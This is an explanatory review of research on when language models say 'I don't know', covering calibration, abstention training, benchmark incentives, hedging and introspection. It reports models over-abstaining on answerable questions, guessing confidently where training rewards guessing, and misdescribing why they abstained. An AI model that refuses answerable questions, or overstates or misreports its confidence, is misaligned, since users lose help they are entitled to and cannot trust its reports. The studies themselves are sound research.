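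Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and measured average precision, which is high when right answers rank above wrong ones. For a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, R-Tuning raised average precision from 51.9% to 68.9% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 67.4% to 77.4% on MMLU subjects left out of training. Smaller models gained little or nothing. On unfamiliar topics in ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6% with R-Tuning and 78.1% without it.

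One attempt per question is also a crude test of knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing will be right a quarter of the time by guessing, and R-Tuning then teaches it to say it is sure. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that samples ten answers per question, measures how much they vary, and marks the more variable half of the questions as unsure. This version generally did better, but the share marked unsure is always half, regardless of how much the model knows.

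Zhang and colleagues conclude that declining to answer is a skill that carries over to new tasks. Li, Tang and Yang, however, found in *Know the Unknown* that models consistently struggle to admit gaps in their knowledge when instructed to, and they suspect that current training sets put too much emphasis on producing answers.

### Changing 1,600 training examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested how much a small part of the training data can change abstention. For each of 64,000 examples from a public dataset for training assistants, they estimated how the probability of abstaining on 300 unanswerable questions would change if that example counted slightly more in training. They ranked the examples by this estimate and selected 1,600, or 2.5% of the data, from either end.

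In one training example that should encourage abstention, a user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply explains that a fictional character's number isn't available. In another that should discourage abstention, a user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the reply confidently compares them. This teaches the model to answer even when the user has offered "I don't know" as an option.

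Luo and colleagues replaced the replies to the selected examples with varied admissions of ignorance, kept the questions, and retrained each model from the same starting point. They then measured how often the models abstained on unanswerable questions from AbstentionBench, a benchmark for abstention:

| Model | Original data | 1,600 random replies rewritten | 1,600 selected replies rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
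| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 63.3% |

The last column gives the better of the results from the two ends of the ranking. For Gemma, that result came from the end that already encouraged abstention, and for the other models, from the end that discouraged abstention. Replacing the selected replies with statements such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request" made the models abstain less.

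The new data made the models abstain more often, but hardly improved their accuracy in choosing when to do so. In OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77.0% to 67.7%. The share of all questions handled correctly stayed at about 70%, and it hardly changed in the other three models either. Luo and colleagues note that F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions caught with the share of abstentions that were appropriate, improved in all four models, but the extra correct abstentions came with about as many needless ones. The Commit-Abstain study found a similar trade-off when it amplified parts of a model's circuit.

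The experiment changed sets of examples, so it can't trace an abstention to a single example. Deleting the 1,600 examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Whether the model admits ignorance evidently depends less on any particular example than on what it learns from the replies to a given kind of question.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A stated probability gives the reader more information than "I don't know", which only divides questions into two groups. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers, for the first time as far as they knew. They gave GPT-3 about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems of varying difficulty and recorded its answers. The training label for each answer was GPT-3's success rate on problems of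 that type. If it solved 61% of them, it learned to write "Confidence: 61%" after each one. Some labels are therefore wrong, since an easy problem such as 10 × 10 gets a low figure if it belongs to a hard type.

They then tested the model on other problems. Some had several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3 got a median of 65% of these right, compared with 21% of the training problems, so it needed to be more confident than in training. Its stated confidence was off by an average of 16.4 points, and the probabilities it assigned to its answers were off by 33.7. But on multiplication and division, its stated confidence was off by 19.0 points and the answer probabilities by only 9.4.

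The fine-tuned model seemed to write only percentages that had appeared in its training. It assigns a learned probability to the text "61%", as it does to any other output.

Later work mostly uses reinforcement learning instead of prepared examples. The model writes several replies to a question, a program scores each one, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the better replies. For reasoning models, the usual score, or reward, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model add a confidence q between 0 and 1 to each answer and changed the reward to

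reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence costs 0.81.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 30%, its average reward is 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09), or 0.09. If it states 90%, the average is −0.27. For an answer with a true chance p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states p, and it then equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

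The second property does not hold for every sensible penalty. Under a common alternative that uses logarithms, the honest 30% answer would earn −0.31 on average. The model could do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that any penalty of the honest type has the second property if it is bounded and not too large relative to the reward for a right answer.

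They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, removing some of the passages needed to answer them, and also tested it on six other sets of questions:

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained with right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
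| Trained with confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second row matches what we would expect from a model that states 100% confidence in every answer. Such a model, wrong on 37.0% of the HotpotQA questions and 46.1% of the others, would have calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.46. The trained model's confidence also separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. The lower calibration error on HotpotQA after ordinary training therefore seems to come entirely from more right answers.

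The model trained with the confidence reward was nearly perfectly calibrated on its training task, but its calibration error on other tasks was 0.21, which is large. In a separate experiment with maths problems, a short warm-up on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty gave the best calibration but substantially lowered accuracy on other subjects.

### Calibration before and after post-training

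OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and the match was clearly worse after post-training. Later studies of open models found the same pattern. The results of Damani and colleagues help explain it, because the models in their last two rows had the same starting model and training task but different rewards. Post-training doesn't have to damage calibration, but a reward that ignores confidence does nothing to preserve it.

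The token probabilities of the model trained with the right/wrong reward still carry some information about whether its answers are correct. The average probability of an answer's tokens was too high, with a calibration error of 0.36 on HotpotQA, but it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72. The confidence that the specially trained model stated had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.69. Damani and colleagues explain the high probabilities by noting that a reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before writing it down.

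Stated confidence has become better calibrated in some commercial models. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and found much lower calibration errors than for earlier models.

A model can have low calibration error and still hallucinate often. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. They would often prefer such a model to withhold its answers, since some users ignore low-confidence warnings.

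### When does guessing pay?

Whether a model should withhold an answer depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with a probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p)L.

This is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L):

| Penalty L | Answering pays above | Average score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
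|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

If a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average. Most benchmarks score answers this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that could give any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench's grading instructions may rate "I don't know" below a reply with factual errors.

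Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions about obscure facts. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never declined. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher. But if each right answer earned a point, each wrong answer lost one, and declining scored zero, o4-mini would score −56.2 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

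The right/wrong reward in reinforcement learning creates the same incentive more directly. A guess with a 5% chance of success earns 0.05 on average, so training makes guesses more likely and "I don't know" less likely. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) introduced Reinforced Hesitation, which changes this reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ plays the role of L. The prompt allows the model to say "I don't know", and the rest of the training procedure stays the same.

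In the first experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model answered every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%. The model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, so it had learned something about which puzzles it could solve.

Large penalties made training less stable. With λ = 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps, then recovered and declined only 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, it ended up declining everything. It probably didn't recover because a model that never answers can't earn a reward for being right.

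The trade-off was less favourable on difficult maths problems, where Mohamadi and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. From their results one can work out how each version would score, in points per 100 problems, under different penalties:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 81.4 | 25.1 |
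| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 60.1 | 35.4 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and removed one right answer per 100 problems. Raising it to 10 removed another 3.5 errors but also almost 25 right answers, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful.

These admissions are also sampled at random, like the rest of a model's output, so a model may decline a puzzle on one attempt and solve it on another. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeatedly gave the model trained with λ = 1 the puzzles it had declined, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

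### Telling a model the penalty

It takes fewer resources to tell an existing model the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues use the term "open rubric" for a question that comes with its scoring rule. They express the rule as partial credit for abstaining. For example, 75% credit for abstaining has the same effect on the best strategy as a penalty of 3 for an error.

They tested four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026, with and without a simple safeguard against hallucination. The safeguard has the model answer twice and then judge whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it replies "I don't know". In each cell below, the first number is the average score without the safeguard and the second the score with it:

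| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

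The safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's ordinary accuracy score, so a developer who cares about accuracy rankings would reject it. When the scoring rule was stated, the safeguard improved every score. Kalai and colleagues use this result to argue for open rubrics.

The table is clearer evidence for using penalties than for stating them. With L = 1, the safeguard raised scores at least as much when the models did not know the rule as when they did. When the stated penalty was zero, abstaining would have been pointless, so under the safeguard the model picked the better of its two answers instead. It is therefore unsurprising that accuracy did not fall.

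Stating the rule changed the models' behaviour. With a penalty of 1 and no safeguard, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 got 46% of the questions right when told to make its best guess and 37% when told nothing, so it had been withholding some correct answers. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated credit for abstaining rose. But they did not abstain enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

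Mohamadi and colleagues found that models showed almost no response to penalties for wrong answers. They told 11 models that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that they could abstain. On school maths, medical exam and graduate science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong. With a 100-point penalty, answering improves the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 99%.

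The two studies used mostly different models and different questions. Models may also detect that they lack an obscure fact more easily than that they made a mistake in a calculation. In both studies, though, models given only instructions still answered much too often.

### Are evaluations to blame?

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or worked at OpenAI, conclude that hallucinations persist largely because benchmarks reward guessing. They argue that separate hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks still penalise models for admitting uncertainty. They want developers to change the main benchmarks to penalise wrong answers and state the scoring rules.

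The arithmetic is sound, but it describes incentives rather than what developers did. The experiment shows that one scoring rule would favour a safeguard and another would not. It did not involve training models under different rules or studying how a company chooses which model to release. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA, so accuracy rankings alone do not determine which models are released. Some evaluations already subtract points for errors, including AA-Omniscience and the net score in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

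Training data and rewards are more immediate causes of guessing than benchmarks. Training on the confident reply about two pieces of music teaches a model to answer, regardless of what the benchmarks measure. So does a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues would answer that developers choose data and rewards to raise benchmark scores. That seems plausible, particularly for rewards, which often use the same grading as the benchmarks.

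Even with better incentives, models would still have trouble deciding when to answer. A model that is told the penalty and still scores below zero either misjudges its chance of being right or fails to act on its judgement. The safeguard improved the scores by comparing two answers, which suggests the models could produce evidence of their uncertainty but did not use it in a single reply.

It is also unclear how well one model can learn to adjust to many penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with varying penalties stated in the prompt. It abstained only slightly more when the penalty was higher, and it did not match the separate models trained for each penalty.

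Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so an evaluation that doesn't specify this is closer to ordinary use. In both cases, the model has to infer from the question that a mistake about an elevator's capacity matters more than one about an acronym. Their scoring also treats every reply as right, wrong or an abstention, so it has no category for a useful hedge such as "I would guess 1998".

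### What developers ask for

Developers publish guidelines for how their models should handle uncertainty. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but does not specify by how much. The ranking alone is therefore not enough to decide whether a model should give an answer that is 60% likely to be right. As the table of penalties shows, the model should answer if the penalty L is 1 and decline if it is 3.

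*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in an earlier version of the spec with their levels of authority. "Express uncertainty" and asking clarifying questions when appropriate were both guidelines, the level that a conversation's context can most easily override. "Do not lie" had a higher level of authority. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified in August 2026 how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

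In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. It asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Like OpenAI's ranking, the constitution sets no numerical threshold.

Written guidelines affect a model only if developers use them to write training examples, score replies or instruct the model in its prompt. A rule to express uncertainty therefore works the same way as R-Tuning or Reinforced Hesitation, by making some tokens more likely after some prompts. If the people or programs that score replies give higher scores to confident answers than to honest admissions of uncertainty, training will favour confident answers, even when the guidelines say otherwise.

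## Does "I don't know" report what the model can and cannot do?

A language model's "I don't know" is only loosely related to what the model can do. Models abstain more often on questions they would get wrong, but they also abstain on questions they can answer, and a small change to the prompt can make a model say "I don't know" or stop it from doing so. When researchers ask models why they abstained, the models tend to cite problems with the question.

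### Apt admissions and admissions that ignorance causes

An admission of ignorance is apt if the model would otherwise have given a wrong answer. Ignorance causes the admission if the model would have answered had it known more. An admission can be apt even if ignorance did not cause it. Suppose a model has learned in training to decline every question about medicine. Many of its admissions will be apt, because it would get many of those questions wrong, but it would decline even if it knew all the answers. A model may also decline because it is unsure when its best guess is right, in which case ignorance causes the admission but the admission is not apt.

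Researchers can test whether a model's "I don't know" is apt by asking the question again without letting it abstain, and marking the answer. To test whether low confidence caused the "I don't know", they have to change how sure the model is while keeping the question and instructions the same. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did both in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four possible answers each, and it chose the right one 63.7% of the time. Then they added a fifth option for abstaining and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. This time GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%.

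GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, measured by the rescaled probability of its chosen answer, predicted which questions it would later decline. Confidence was a much better predictor than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

But GPT-4o also said "I don't know" to many questions it could answer. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered was 69.1%, only 5.4 points higher than when it had to answer every question. If it had done about equally well on those questions in the first round, then it had correctly answered about 60% of the questions it later declined. The warning probably made it decline too often.

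For the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues steered the internal vectors of Gemma 3 27B. The steering direction was the difference between the model's average vectors on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and on 25 where it preferred an answer only slightly. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The model abstained on 66.5% of new questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

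This is good evidence that an internal state controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the state is confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how much probability the model gave to the abstention option, so the direction may also reflect a tendency to pick that option.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. A prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

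### Adding an "Unknown" option

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, changed only the list of permitted answers. They used logic problems that give some facts and a conclusion, and ask whether the conclusion is true or false. Half of the problems came from FLD, a set of artificial deduction problems, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary English. All 1,000 had a definite answer. The researchers ran each problem with the options "True" and "False", and again with "Unknown" added:

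| Model | Problems | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

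On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models abstained on 34.5% of the problems. Ling and colleagues call this Abstention Inflation. The effect was stable, since the models abstained in all three repeat runs on about two thirds of the affected problems. Moving "Unknown" within the list changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points.

The wording of the third option hardly mattered either. When it was "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown", the models chose it almost as often, with differences of at most 6.2 points. One model output, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." Ling and colleagues take this as a sign that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention. But the quoted model had inferred what a third option next to "True" and "False" was probably for, and used it that way. The result shows that abstention doesn't depend on a particular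 word, but it doesn't show that the model was sure of the answer.

Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and reran the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got 66.1% right, where guessing would give 50%. If they knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 32%, because 32% plus half of the remaining 68% is 66%. But they would get the same score if they had about a 66% chance of being right on every problem. In that case, abstaining would be sensible whenever the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about twice the reward for a right one. So the rerun shows that many of these admissions were misplaced, but it doesn't show that the models had the answers and withheld them.

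The admissions were also somewhat informative. The averages imply that, without the extra option, the models correctly answered roughly 86% of the problems they did not later decline and 66% of those they did. On a separate set of problems whose facts don't settle the conclusion, they chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time.

The models' explanations were worse than their choices. Ling and colleagues asked them whether they had abstained because they were incapable or because the problem was objectively unanswerable. Although all of these problems were answerable, the models said they were unanswerable in 94.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the set of problems. However, "Unknown" in a logic problem usually means that the facts don't settle the conclusion, so the models may have repeated a mistake about the problem instead of misreporting their own abilities.

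This reading may also explain why adding "Unknown" to four-option multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and other subjects lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. One of the four listed answers to an exam question is normally correct, whereas "neither follows" is a normal result in logic. The lettered format doesn't explain the small effect, because the logic problems gave nearly the same results when the options were A for true, B for false and C for unknown.

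Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example conversations, seems to strengthen the effect. In the two smallest Gemma 4 models, the instruction-tuned versions chose "Unknown" more often than the pretrained ones. Larger instruction-tuned models chose it less often, and the gap had largely closed at 26 and 31 billion parameters.

Ling and colleagues also argue that the last layers override a correct answer that earlier layers and the written reasoning still contain. In the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B, the extra option raised the probability of "Unknown" mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers, much as the Commit-Abstain Circuit turns towards abstention late. But Ling and colleagues did not check whether earlier layers contained the right answer. A classifier that read the reasoning behind the abstentions found the correct conclusion in 40.6% of cases and the opposite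 one in 37.4%, a difference that chance could explain. They acknowledge both limits.

### Noticing missing information and answering anyway

Reasoning models often make the opposite mistake. They write that a question lacks necessary information, then assume something to fill the gap and give a definite answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two models did this on questions with missing information, including maths problems and medical cases. Another language model judged whether the reasoning identified the missing information, and the researchers compared this judgement with the final answer.

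They also tried three remedies. The first was a prompt telling the model to check for missing information before solving. The second was reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and appropriate abstentions. The third, which they call Judge-Then-Solve, trained the model to first write a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable", and to stop reasoning if the question was unanswerable.

| | DeepSeek model: noticed | DeepSeek model: abstained | Qwen3 model: noticed | Qwen3 model: abstained |
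|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Prompt to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

By default, the original models abstained in only about 40% of the cases in which their reasoning had identified the problem, and in the rest they kept trying to find an answer. Gu and colleagues call this the detection-to-abstention gap. A prompt closed most of the gap, so the models could evidently act on what they had written.

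Judge-Then-Solve almost closed the gap, but that is partly a result of its format, because a model that has written "unanswerable" only has to stop. It did not help the Qwen3 model detect more incomplete questions than the prompt did, and the model still missed 27% of them. The method also lowered accuracy on complete questions, from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for the Qwen3 model.

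### Is the fault in the question or in the model?

A useful "I don't know" would help the user decide what to do next. If the question is incomplete, the user can add information. If the model lacks the knowledge or skill, the user can search elsewhere or use a stronger model. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models can tell these cases apart. Each model had to answer, say that the question was at fault ("data uncertain") or say that the question was beyond its own abilities ("model uncertain").

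The test contains more than 3,500 questions. Some have no definite answer or lack a necessary fact. The others, such as olympiad maths problems and questions that normally require a web search, have a single correct answer but are very hard without outside help. For this second group, "model uncertain" was the right label whenever the model failed to find the answer.

Models confused flaws in a question with their own limitations, in both directions. One problem gives the ratio between two people's chocolate production but no actual amount, and asks for the total. Models often introduced a variable for the missing amount and then attributed their failure to their own inability to solve the problem. Another question asks which joke editors removed from the Wikipedia page for "Dragon" on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it frequently called the question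 vague or unverifiable.

Ren and colleagues scored each label by F1, which falls when a model misses cases or applies the label wrongly. On questions that require knowledge, Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 for "data uncertain" and 4.0 for "model uncertain", and Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 and 29.0. By their formula, a model that called every question "data uncertain", meaning that the question is at fault, would score 66.7 and 0. Qwen3-8B did little better than that, so Ren and colleagues' conclusion that models are reasonably good at recognising faulty questions seems too generous.

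Some models did much better, including Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 82.5 and 86.6 on the maths questions. Reasoning did not reliably help. The largest Qwen3 model scored 84.8 for "model uncertain" on maths without reasoning, but its reasoning version scored 0.0. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning teaches a model to expect a solution, so that when it can't find one, it attributes the failure to the question.

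Ordinary training may never teach a model to distinguish unanswerable problems from ones that are too hard for it. As Ling and colleagues point out, examples of abstention look the same in both cases. Ren and colleagues therefore trained two small models by rewarding the correct label. The training problems were all mathematical, but recognition of the models' own limits improved on both maths and knowledge questions. For Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, the "model uncertain" score rose from 18.7 to 60.8 on maths and from 35.6 to 54.1 on knowledge, with no loss of accuracy.

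### Do hedges and percentages track uncertainty?

Models can also express doubt while answering, with phrases such as "I think" or "probably". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure whether such hedges match the model's own uncertainty. For an answer with one claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

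Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on the answer's wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. Suppose a model says that someone was born in 1961, and 8 of the 20 further answers give another year, so its confidence is 0.6. If it states the year flatly, its decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness is 0.6. If it uses a hedge that readers take to mean 65%, its faithfulness is 0.95.

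Yona and colleagues averaged the results so that every level of confidence counted equally. On this measure, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Five GPT and Gemini models scored 0.52 to 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because they never hedged. When the prompt asked them to express uncertainty, Gemini Ultra scored highest, with 0.70 on one set of questions, but most scores stayed below 0.6. The models sometimes hedged with this prompt, but their hedges often didn't match their confidence.

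These scores depend on how people understand the hedges. A model might use "perhaps" in its own way but consistently, so a user could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in other sentences with the same hedge.

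The averages worked fairly well within one set of questions but less well on others. For GPT-5, the typical error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set to the next, but largely because sentences without a hedge ranked highest. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between the rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So a reader can learn something about a model's confidence from whether it hedges, but much less from whether it uses "perhaps" or "probably".

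Confidence stated as a percentage is no better by default. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. Training can improve both percentages and hedges. *Beyond Binary Rewards* improves the percentages with rewards for stated confidence, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models on answers hedged to match how consistently the model gives them.

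Stated confidence seems to reflect something that models use in deciding whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues asked four models to rate their answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings helped predict which questions the models would later decline, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. Yet the ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than those probabilities did.

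Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models should aim for faithful hedges instead of trying to abstain on every error. In their simulation, a confidence score separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, which is typical of published results. Using that score to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining would discard 52% of the correct answers. They propose that "I am uncertain" should mean the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. A model could meet this standard without knowing what is true. However, a model that always gives the same wrong answer would also meet it by sounding certain, so faithful hedges would not flag consistent errors.

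### What introspection experiments add

When a model says "I don't know", it sounds as if it has examined itself and is reporting the result. Philosophers call people's special access to their own mental states privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice directly but others have to infer from behaviour. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) turns this into a test, in which a model's report about itself should be more accurate than another model's judgement based on the same text.

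Some apparent successes may not pass this test. In one experiment, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its sampling is. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* notes that the model generally reports a low temperature when the prompt asks for a "factual" sentence. Another model could make the same guess from the prompt.

Other results are mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour. Song and colleagues, however, found that models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

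The experiment most relevant to "I don't know" is in *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. It tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some probes used the model's own internal vectors for a question, and others used a different model's vectors for the same question. Across all questions, the other model's vectors usually worked about as well. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so a probe can do well by detecting which questions are hard for models in general.

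Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own vectors now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none on maths problems. Models therefore seem to have a little private information about which facts they know, but most of what predicts their mistakes is visible from outside. This also makes an apt "I don't know" weaker evidence that a model is reporting on its own abilities, because it could produce many such answers just by recognising hard questions.

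Another type of experiment changes a model's internal state and tests whether the model detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might inject "thoughts" into them. On some trials, he added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the model's internal vectors. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and named the concept correctly. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms.

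Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an injected vector makes a model's state unusual, so a model that detects only that something is odd will seem to detect the injection. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used, so his result may still reflect something more specific than detecting an unusual state.

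They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal vectors. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models. When the researchers changed the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

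Even if a model clearly succeeded at detecting injected concepts, we would learn little about its admissions of ignorance. Noticing an added vector is a different task from noticing a missing fact, since nothing unusual has to happen in a model that never learned someone's birthday. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate self-reports often can't establish introspection on their own, and that researchers need evidence about the mechanism behind them.

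### Is "I don't know" an assertion?

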